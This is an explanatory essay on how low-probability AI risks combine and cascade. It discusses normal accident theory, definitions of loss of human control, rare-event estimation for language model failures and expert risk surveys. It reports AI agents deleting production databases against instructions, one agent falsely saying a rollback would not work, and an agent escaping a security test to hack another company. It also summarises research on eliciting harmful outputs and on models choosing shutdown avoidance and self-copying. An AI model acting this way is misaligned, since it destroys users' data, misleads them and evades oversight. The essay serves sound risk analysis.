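# Cascading and Compounding Low-Probability Risks from Advanced AI

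## What compounding risk and loss of human control mean

Compounding risk is the danger that two or more harms do more damage together, or are more likely to happen together, than separate estimates of them imply. It matters most for low-probability risks, which are harms that assessors judge unlikely in a stated period or number of uses, however severe they would be. Engineers and sociologists have long studied how harms combine in power grids, nuclear plants and banks. With advanced AI, the most serious outcome under discussion is loss of human control, in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what AI systems, or processes that depend on them, are doing.

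A small case from July 2025 shows how failures can compound. An AI coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, although its user, Jason Lemkin, had repeatedly instructed it to change nothing. The agent then stated that a rollback, the standard way of restoring lost data, would not work. That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand, as Fortune (2025) reported. Either failure would have been manageable alone, since Lemkin could have gone straight to the rollback if the agent had not misinformed him, and would have had nothing to recover if it had not deleted the database. Together they left him with missing data and a false belief that a rollback could not restore it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* links the delay in recovery to that belief.

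The two failures were not independent, though. The same agent produced both in one session, and the question of a rollback would not have come up without the deletion. How likely such a pair is depends on how the failures are connected and on what "likely" means.

### Chances per use, per year and per period

A probability per use is the chance that one use of a system, such as a query, a command or a car journey, ends in the harm. A probability per year is the chance of at least one such harm in a year of operation, and a probability per period is the chance over any span the assessor chooses, such as a decade or the service life of a model. If every use carries the same chance p and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

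In a hypothetical system that people use 100,000 times a year, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has about a 9.5% chance of happening at least once in a year and about a 63% chance in a decade. One person can therefore call the risk negligible while another expects to see the failure happen, even when both are reading the same estimate.

Both assumptions behind the formula are doubtful for AI. Developers replace models often and the number of uses keeps growing, so a yearly estimate is soon out of date. And if one model serves every user, a flaw in it can cause many failures at once. For a given p, this clustering makes years without failures more common than the formula implies, but makes the years with failures much worse.

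### Four patterns

*Coincidence* is the overlap of failures that have separate causes. If two independent failures each have a 1% chance in a given year (an illustrative figure), both happen in only 0.01% of years, and they still have to overlap in time. Coincidence is less rare than this suggests because faults can lie dormant. In November 2026, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online went down for nearly a day, cutting off 450 million users. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft blamed two separate bugs, one that had gone unnoticed for three months and another that had appeared the day before. A fault that goes unnoticed for three months leaves about two thousand hours for a second one to occur, far more than if engineers had repaired it within the hour.

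*Common cause* means that a single fault or condition makes several systems or safeguards fail together. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. The same command erased the backups, because the company's cloud provider had set up its storage in a way that allowed this. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The chance of losing both the database and the backups was the chance of that one command, which is much higher than the chance of losing the database multiplied by the chance of losing the backups.

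A *cascade* is a sequence in which one failure causes or enables the next. The day after the Exchange outage, router trouble at a US Federal Aviation Administration site in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar feeds, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. The likelihood of a cascade depends on conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. If, in the illustration above, the second failure has a 50% chance of following the first, the chance of both rises fiftyfold, from 0.01% to 0.5%, even though the first is no more likely than before.

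*Feedback* turns the sequence into a loop, in which the output of a process returns as input and strengthens or dampens the process. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, gives an analogy from the engineer Liz Fong-Jones. A traffic light stops working, cars back up, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is stuck. Something similar happened at Microsoft, where extra traffic and reduced capacity overwhelmed the servers during their recovery. Feedback can also dampen a process, as when people hear of the jam and stay at home.

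Real events tend to combine these patterns. During a San Francisco blackout in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars met dark traffic signals across the city. The cars treat such signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask for remote confirmation first. On an ordinary day, those requests would have been spread out. Waymo (2025) says that its fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and in some cases added to the congestion. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed this problem, because the backlog came from many requests arriving at once. The power cut was thus a common cause that set off a cascade, and if the added congestion led to more requests, the cascade would have become a loop.

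It can be hard to tell the patterns apart even afterwards. The November 2026 outages also hit United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and an internal network of the National Security Agency, all within a week, and officials ruled out cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, pointed to a shared condition, saying that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities, so companies are patching on a much larger scale, and hurried patches break things. Fong-Jones countered that the incidents had very little in common. Walker's figures fit coincidence somewhat better. Americans filed nearly 6 million problem reports in the seven days to November 16, the highest weekly total in a year, but there were only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. If the patching rush were raising the rate of big failures, one would expect more of them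 over the whole month. Still, one month is a short record and "major" is a crude category, so Clayton's explanation remains possible.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

The best-known explanation of why people who check every component can still miss how failures combine comes from the Yale sociologist Charles Perrow, whose 1984 book *Normal Accidents* grew out of a study of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, bases the theory on two variables, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts share components, sit close together and feed back into one another, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs, so small failures can interact in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling is roughly the absence of slack. Steps cannot wait, their order cannot change, and the only substitutes are those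 the designers provided in advance, so the effects can spread before anyone understands them.

A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, four things failed. One was a newly installed safety device, and the other three had failed before. Perrow claims that the staff would have handled any of the four easily if it had happened alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the core melted.

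Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He stresses that full catastrophes are rare, since many conditions have to coincide. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed somewhere between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None caused a disaster on that scale, because the wind, the time of day or the number of people nearby was different. An assessor who counted only catastrophes would have put the American rate at zero, although a release with that potential happened almost once a year. Starting from the releases, the estimated rate of catastrophe depends on how often the remaining conditions coincide.

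Normal accident theory applies to fewer accidents than its reputation suggests. Perrow (2012) argues in *Getting to Catastrophe* that Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima were not normal accidents, because a normal accident happens even though everyone tries hard to be safe, and the managers in those cases had not. A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level make a large difference in risky systems. Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal and found High Reliability Theory inadequate. He later argued that redundant safety devices may do more harm than good, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on adding more safeguards.

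*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly cautions that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the interactions in it. The PocketOS deletion shows why. It was extremely tightly coupled, taking the company from normal operation to an empty disk in nine seconds, but it involved little complexity. Anyone who knew how the provider stored backups could have predicted the result, so in Perrow's terms it looks like an ordinary preventable failure. Narrower permissions would have been enough to stop it.

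### AI as a complex system

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems, together with the processes that train them and the settings that use them, form what physicists and biologists call a complex system, in which many parts interact and their joint behaviour is hard to infer from the parts. They point to fast nonlinear growth, abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models scale, feedback loops, cascades, and the rare extreme outcomes known as tail risks.

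Much of the argument rests on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many products. A minor defect in such a model reaches every product built on it, so failures in separate products may be correlated even when they look independent. Kolt and colleagues cite evidence that the correlation goes beyond shared bugs, because models that write insecure code also tend to give malicious advice and act deceptively in settings unrelated to code. These failures have a common cause in the sense above, with the model as the shared condition.

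In one example of feedback, algorithms that predict house prices influence those prices, which then become data for later predictions. In another, text that models generate ends up in the training data of later models, so errors can build up over generations. Developers also increasingly use AI models to evaluate the safety of other AI models, and a blind spot shared by both models could let a flaw go undetected.

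On this view, how far a problem spreads depends on how interconnected the systems are. An AI system in a closed environment poses less severe risks than the same system connected to water treatment or financial markets. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) examines such scenarios for smart electricity grids and social welfare, where the risk emerges from interactions among several AI agents. Its exploratory method shows that these patterns are possible but does not estimate how often they would occur.

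Kolt and colleagues conclude that when harm spreads exponentially, the damage from waiting for better evidence multiplies, while the burden of acting early (demanding extra guardrails after interim test results, say) often just adds up. So cost-benefit analysis, which critics usually use to argue against precaution, can sometimes support it. The argument is valid, but it depends on harm spreading exponentially. Pandemics, their main analogy, have a measured rate of spread. For most AI failures, nobody has measured whether a disturbance multiplies at all, and Kolt and colleagues leave specific settings to future work. Complexity theory gives good reasons to look for dependence and feedback in AI, but it does not establish that a given system has enough of either to be dangerous.

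### Definitions of loss of human control

Estimating whether a chain of failures might end in loss of control also requires an agreed definition of loss of control, and there is none. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two definitions that came out of large consultations. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues test both on a coding agent that wiped a production database against explicit instructions, much like the Replit case. The incident arguably counts under the European definition and clearly does not under the other, so competent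 people could disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

They propose their own scale with three degrees of loss of control. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. They developed the scale by reviewing 130 works, which contained 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, and those estimates range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Deviation covers damage up to about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national-level threats.

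The scale has two axes, severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Separating them is useful, but Stix and colleagues lacked data and used the same economic figure for both. Every scenario therefore falls on one diagonal line, and the chart cannot show a severe loss that people end within a day or a mild one that never ends. A future in which people survive but permanently lose control would also be hard to place, because it is neither containable nor extinction.

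*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has departed so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator is "no longer able to prevent, constrain, or revert" the results. The institute borrows a method from intelligence agencies, which watch for signs of a threat before it arrives. It lists seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and grades the situation from level 0 (no indicators observed anywhere) to level 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective). The report also says that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. That statement now looks dated. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) describes how, in July 2026,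 an OpenAI agent escaped from a confined security test and hacked into another AI company's systems.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that such definitions never say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Being in control then takes four things:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
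- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening;
- enough capacity to cope with whatever disturbances the environment throws up (they borrow the term "requisite variety" from cybernetics);
- sufficient agreement between the goals of the parts and the goals of the whole.

On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do its job, even though no AI runs it. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level, so a company may lose control of its billing without any noticeable effect on the country.

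This approach is the most helpful of the three for combined risks, because separate disruptions may accumulate without a single rogue system causing them. But it is very broad. Chin and colleagues say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and the term covers both an overloaded court and the end of human self-government, so it doesn't indicate how serious a case is. The definition at the opening of this section therefore combines two of the approaches. It keeps the institute's test, whether people can still prevent, limit or reverse what is happening, and applies it also to processes that depend on AI, as Chin and colleagues would want. The severity of each case has to be stated separately.

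### Speed and recovery

Loss of control can be sudden or gradual, and recoverable or permanent, but how fast it happens is a poor guide to whether it can be reversed. The PocketOS deletion took seconds, and the company was back after 30 hours. A slow loss may be harder to undo because the skills and institutions needed to reverse it weaken in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their scale because they consider it too uncertain. This excludes much of the debate on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over economic and political functions. Under the related accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions could add up to a catastrophe.

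"Recoverable" also covers several different tasks. Stix and colleagues count two under persistence: preventing the AI system from taking further harmful actions, and interrupting the harmful process it has already started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which does not include standing the fallen ones up again. For most victims, restoring what was lost is the part that matters. In the Replit case, the agent was easy to stop and the damage was no longer spreading, but the data was gone until Lemkin restored it. Restoration depends on recovery capacity, which is the people, institutions and resources that can bring back normal working. A series of failures can use up that capacity even when each of them is small.

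### The assessment question

Vague claims about compounding risk are nearly impossible to check. "AI could bring down the power supply" could describe anything from a few hours' outage in one town to the end of industrial society. A claim can be assessed if it specifies the outcome, the period, the chain of events, and the chance of recovery, because each part can then turn out to be wrong. A hypothetical example is that a region will lose electricity for more than a week at some point in the next five years because several grid operators rely on the same forecasting model and a faulty update gives them all wrong forecasts. The claim would also include the chance that crews restore power before hospitals run out of fuel.

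Assessing compounding risk starts with estimating the probability of each event, then correcting for causes the events share, and then determining whether the resulting disturbance fades or grows. These steps make it possible to examine whether information disruption, bias at scale and AI in biotechnology could together lead to loss of human control. Choosing where to intervene comes last, because it depends on which link in the chain contributes most of the risk.

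## Estimating the chance of a single rare event

If each use of an AI system fails with probability p, it goes well with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is one in ten million and people use the system 100 million times. The expected number of failures, np, is then 10. The chance of no failures is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000, so at least one failure is almost certain. About 94% of such deployments would have between 5 and 16 failures. But a developer who ran 10,000 tests before release would have had only a one in a thousand chance of seeing the failure.

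People often use np as a shortcut for the chance of at least one failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does so for a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. The shortcut gives 100%, but the full formula gives 63%, because some days have two or more harmful outputs and more than a third have none. The shortcut is accurate only when np is far below 1. However, np is always the correct expected number of failures, even if the failures cluster.

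### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs N independent tests and sees no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but a high rate would make a clean record implausible. Statisticians usually set the upper limit, p, at the rate that would give a clean record only a 5% chance, so they solve (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/N, a result known as the "rule of three".

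If a million tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 per million, and at that rate a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate could be far lower or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. A single failure among them would raise the bound by more than half, from about 3/N to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of tests.

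Demonstrating high reliability therefore takes many tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that benchmarks on which models score almost perfectly can hide the gap between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, a hundredfold difference in failure rate. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, and 300,000 to support 99.999%.

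The rule also holds only if the tests resemble use. Testing a model on a million ordinary questions puts no upper limit on the event's probability when an attacker writes the prompt, and a million near-copies of one question provide much less evidence than a million independent tests. Even if the tests are perfectly representative, a model in public use receives far more queries than testers can run. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events almost impossible to see in testing will occur with non-negligible frequency once a model is in public use.

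### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Testers can learn more from each query by sampling many answers to it, since a language model picks its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that a safe model should refuse, without trying to trick the models. When each model gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. The ranking also changed, since Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.6% on single answers but was ten percentage points lower after repeated sampling.

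An automated judge marked the answers, and at this volume even rare mistakes can distort the results. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced harm even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge errs much less often than that, at least on Olmo's refusals, but false alarms could still account for some of the rise in the other models.

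### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

The best-known attempt to predict failures that testers have not yet seen comes from a group based largely at the AI company Anthropic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the observation that a failed attempt to elicit bad behaviour still carries information. One query may have a chance of one in a thousand of working and another one in a billion, although a single try at either would almost certainly produce a refusal. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Their method works as follows:

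1. Collect a few hundred queries of the kind that users will send.
2. Measure the elicitation probability q of each, either by sampling many answers or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence.
3. Convert each q to a score, −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
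5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score at that point back to a probability. This is the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. If the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the line becomes straight for high enough scores. Jones and colleagues chose Gumbel partly by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training, so the main evidence for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

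To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% of at least one in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, and a straight line on this scale means it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen nothing wrong.

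Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples as small as 100 queries to forecast results for as many as 90,000. They compared these forecasts with those of a simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Forecasts of the worst query were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the simpler method. The main method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average.

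The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The line-fitting method underestimated the risk from the worst query 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. The gap was wider for forecasts of the share of queries that routinely elicit the behaviour, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude for line-fitting and more than 3 for log-normal. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a deployment is harmful when users sample one answer per query. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer, as in the formula at the start of this section, but with a different p for each query.

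They then studied misaligned behaviour instead of misuse, writing 100,000 sets of background instructions for an AI assistant and giving it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method, although the two methods did about equally well on averages over sets of ten questions. Choosing a multiple-choice answer about avoiding shutdown is also very different from actually resisting shutdown.

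The forecasts rest on ten data points, so a slightly different test set can change them, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight. The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses requires six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work over that range but lacked the resources to check. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, but attackers adapt their queries to the model.

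### Making rare failures common

Measuring very small elicitation probabilities by counting is slow, and most later work tries to speed it up. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already compared methods on small models and found that importance sampling worked best. This method samples from a source in which the failure is common, then corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues apply it by altering a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For illustration, if half the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times more likely than in the original, each counts as 1/5,000 and the estimate is one in 10,000.

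The method matched the results of brute-force counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 samples were enough. But the brute-force figures came from 10,000 samples per request, which can hardly detect anything rarer than one in 10,000, so the comparison doesn't test the method on probabilities around one in a billion.

The altered model can also miss some kinds of failure, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. For example, a model might sometimes give harmful answers in role-play and sometimes when it misreads a foreign language, while the alteration encourages only the role-play failures. The tester then collects plenty of failures and gets an estimate that looks stable but leaves out the language failures. If a language failure does turn up, its weight is so large that it can dominate the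 estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce the problem by blending the altered model with the original, or by switching back to the original partway through an answer.

Other methods sample only from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) check partly written answers and spend more of the sampling budget on those that seem to be heading for the failure. A related approach splits the rare event into more likely steps. A one-in-a-million chance, for example, is the product of six one-in-ten chances, and a few hundred samples give a fair estimate of each. The difficulty is measuring how close a sample is to the next step. In the classical version, an expert has to write a function for this by hand, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify in *SCARCE* as the obstacle for modern AI systems.

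Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, extrapolate across models instead. They blend a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with a version of it that no longer refuses harmful requests. They measure how often the blends comply, then extend the trend back to the unblended model to estimate its rate. They acknowledge that the pattern they rely on is empirical and may not hold elsewhere.

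A precise figure for one prompt may still be of little use. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so they also use extreme value theory to predict the harm from untested queries. There is also no obvious way to say which method is best, because an estimate ten times too low can lead auditors to miss a real failure, while one ten times too high wastes their time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule that lets the assessor decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Dorman and colleagues describe the field as "still in its infancy", which seems fair, since most of these methods have been shown to work only where slower counting could check them.

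### Events without a record

None of this helps estimate the chance that AI concentrates power in a few hands or contributes to a war, because nobody can run society 10,000 times. Assessors have to rely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this practice by pointing to the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger. They had no large statistical trials to draw on either, but a decision was due, and doing nothing also carries risks.

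The largest recent exercise of this kind for AI is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems pursuing goals of their own. For each risk, they distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. They did this for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new AI-specific safeguards, and a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which governments and organisations make cost-effective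 efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the average expert gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities ranked highest at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), concentration of power (18.0%) and competition between developers or states (16.6%). Mitigations lowered every estimate, and competition had the largest proportional drop, to about 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: the top three, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

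How alarming these figures are depends on what counts as a catastrophe. On the study's scale, it could mean either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. If experts added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year would reach the new threshold. An expert who expects expensive cybercrime and another who fears an engineered pandemic could therefore give the same answer. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", which a reader could easily mistake for a one-in-five chance of millions of deaths, an estimate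 the study does not contain.

Averages also hide disagreement. If, for example, a fifth of a panel says 80% and everyone else says 5%, the mean is 20%, which nobody on the panel believes. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts diverged sharply over the chance of catastrophe. Their range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how much the average would vary with a different sample of experts, not how far experts as a group might be from the truth.

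These estimates may be too high. Many raters volunteered, and each rated only risks within their declared expertise, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. Earlier research found that specialists often assign much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do. Saeri and colleagues mention tournaments that produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophe by 2030, at least 60 times lower than their own highest estimate. But one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the gap reflects differences in both who was asked and what they were asked, and we can't separate the two using the published numbers.

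The study is better evidence of what experts worry about and where they expect ordinary precautions to help than of how often catastrophes will happen. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. The ranking barely separates the five most severe risks, which score between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale. The experts also did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends on how far the 24 risks overlap.

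### When the reasoning may be wrong

Very small estimates have the opposite weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability that the reader wants is

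P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues then suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

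The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. Besides arithmetic errors, an argument can fail because its model or theory is incomplete. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the theory of the day did not include radioactivity.

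Their main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put one such risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far larger than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers found a flaw in the argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the later collider at CERN, a level of confidence that no human argument can support.

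Ord and colleagues argue that correcting a flaw in a one-in-a-billion risk estimate will almost always raise it, because there is almost no room for the risk to be lower. For the same reason, their argument is irrelevant to estimates like those of the Delphi panel, since a small chance of error hardly changes a figure of 10% or 20%. They add that a second, independent argument reduces the remaining doubt, as does having other people repeat the calculations. They also address the worry that tiny doubts would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, by pointing out that *not* dropping it is just as likely to end the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that this worry hardly arises for AI, since the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny.

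The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that they have very little idea what it should be for colliders, yet the total risk depends heavily on it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in their example would be only two in a billion. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. When the two researchers repaired the Brookhaven analysis, the estimated risk fell. So the formula shows that a tiny estimate is fragile, but it cannot provide a better one without evidence about what happens when such arguments fail.

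There is a little evidence on how often forecasts of AI failure rates are wrong. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were too high or too low by more than a factor of ten in over a quarter of cases, even though the test queries came from the same source as the deployment queries. Anyone who uses such a forecast to claim a failure rate of one in a billion should allow for much more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong.

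Errors of this kind also do not average out over many uses. Suppose the same illustrative numbers describe the failure rate per use of a system that people use a billion times. If the reasoning is sound, which has a 99.9% chance, there will be about one failure. If it is flawed, there will be about a million, because the same mistake applies to every use. Neither outcome is close to the 1,000 failures that the average rate of one in a million would suggest.

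## Combining risks that share causes

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks to work out how separate failures combine into an accident. An invented example shows how they differ. A company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices, and the agent orders a wrong payment for 1% of them. A second AI system and a clerk each check every order, and each misses 10% of the wrong ones. The company wants to know how often a wrong payment goes out.

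### Three ways to draw an accident

A *fault tree* starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. Under "a wrong payment goes out", an AND gate joins the three events that must all happen: the agent makes an error, the checker misses it, and the clerk misses it. Under "the agent makes an error", an OR gate joins two alternatives, misreading a genuine invoice and believing a forged one. If the events under the AND gate are independent, their probabilities multiply, and a wrong payment goes out for 1 in 10,000 invoices. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends fault trees for finding "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident. This tree has two, one with a misread invoice and one with a forgery, and both include the checker's miss and the clerk's. The tree does not show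 the size of the wrong payment, which could be ten dollars or ten million.

An *event tree* starts from a single event, here the agent's error, and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard. If the checker or the clerk catches the error, the company loses a few minutes. If neither does, a further branch can show whether the bank recalls the money, so the tree can separate mild outcomes from severe ones. Each branch's probability depends on what happened earlier in the tree, so the clerk's branch needs the chance of missing an error *that the checker has already missed*. If that is 32.5% rather than 10%, wrong payments go out for 3.25 in 10,000 invoices, over three times the first estimate. However, the tree doesn't explain the 32.5%, which someone has to supply.

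A *Bayesian network* can show how a shared cause links two failures. It joins events by arrows from causes to effects and gives a table of probabilities for each event given its causes. Suppose that one error in ten comes from a skilful forgery, which deceives the checker 55% of the time and the clerk 55% of the time, and that each misses only 5% of other errors. Each still misses 10% of errors overall. But once the checker has missed an error, the chance that it came from a forgery rises from 10% to 55%, which raises the clerk's chance of missing it to 32.5%. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If both miss an error and a wrong payment goes out, there is a 93% chance that the invoice was forged, so an investigator would look for forgery first.

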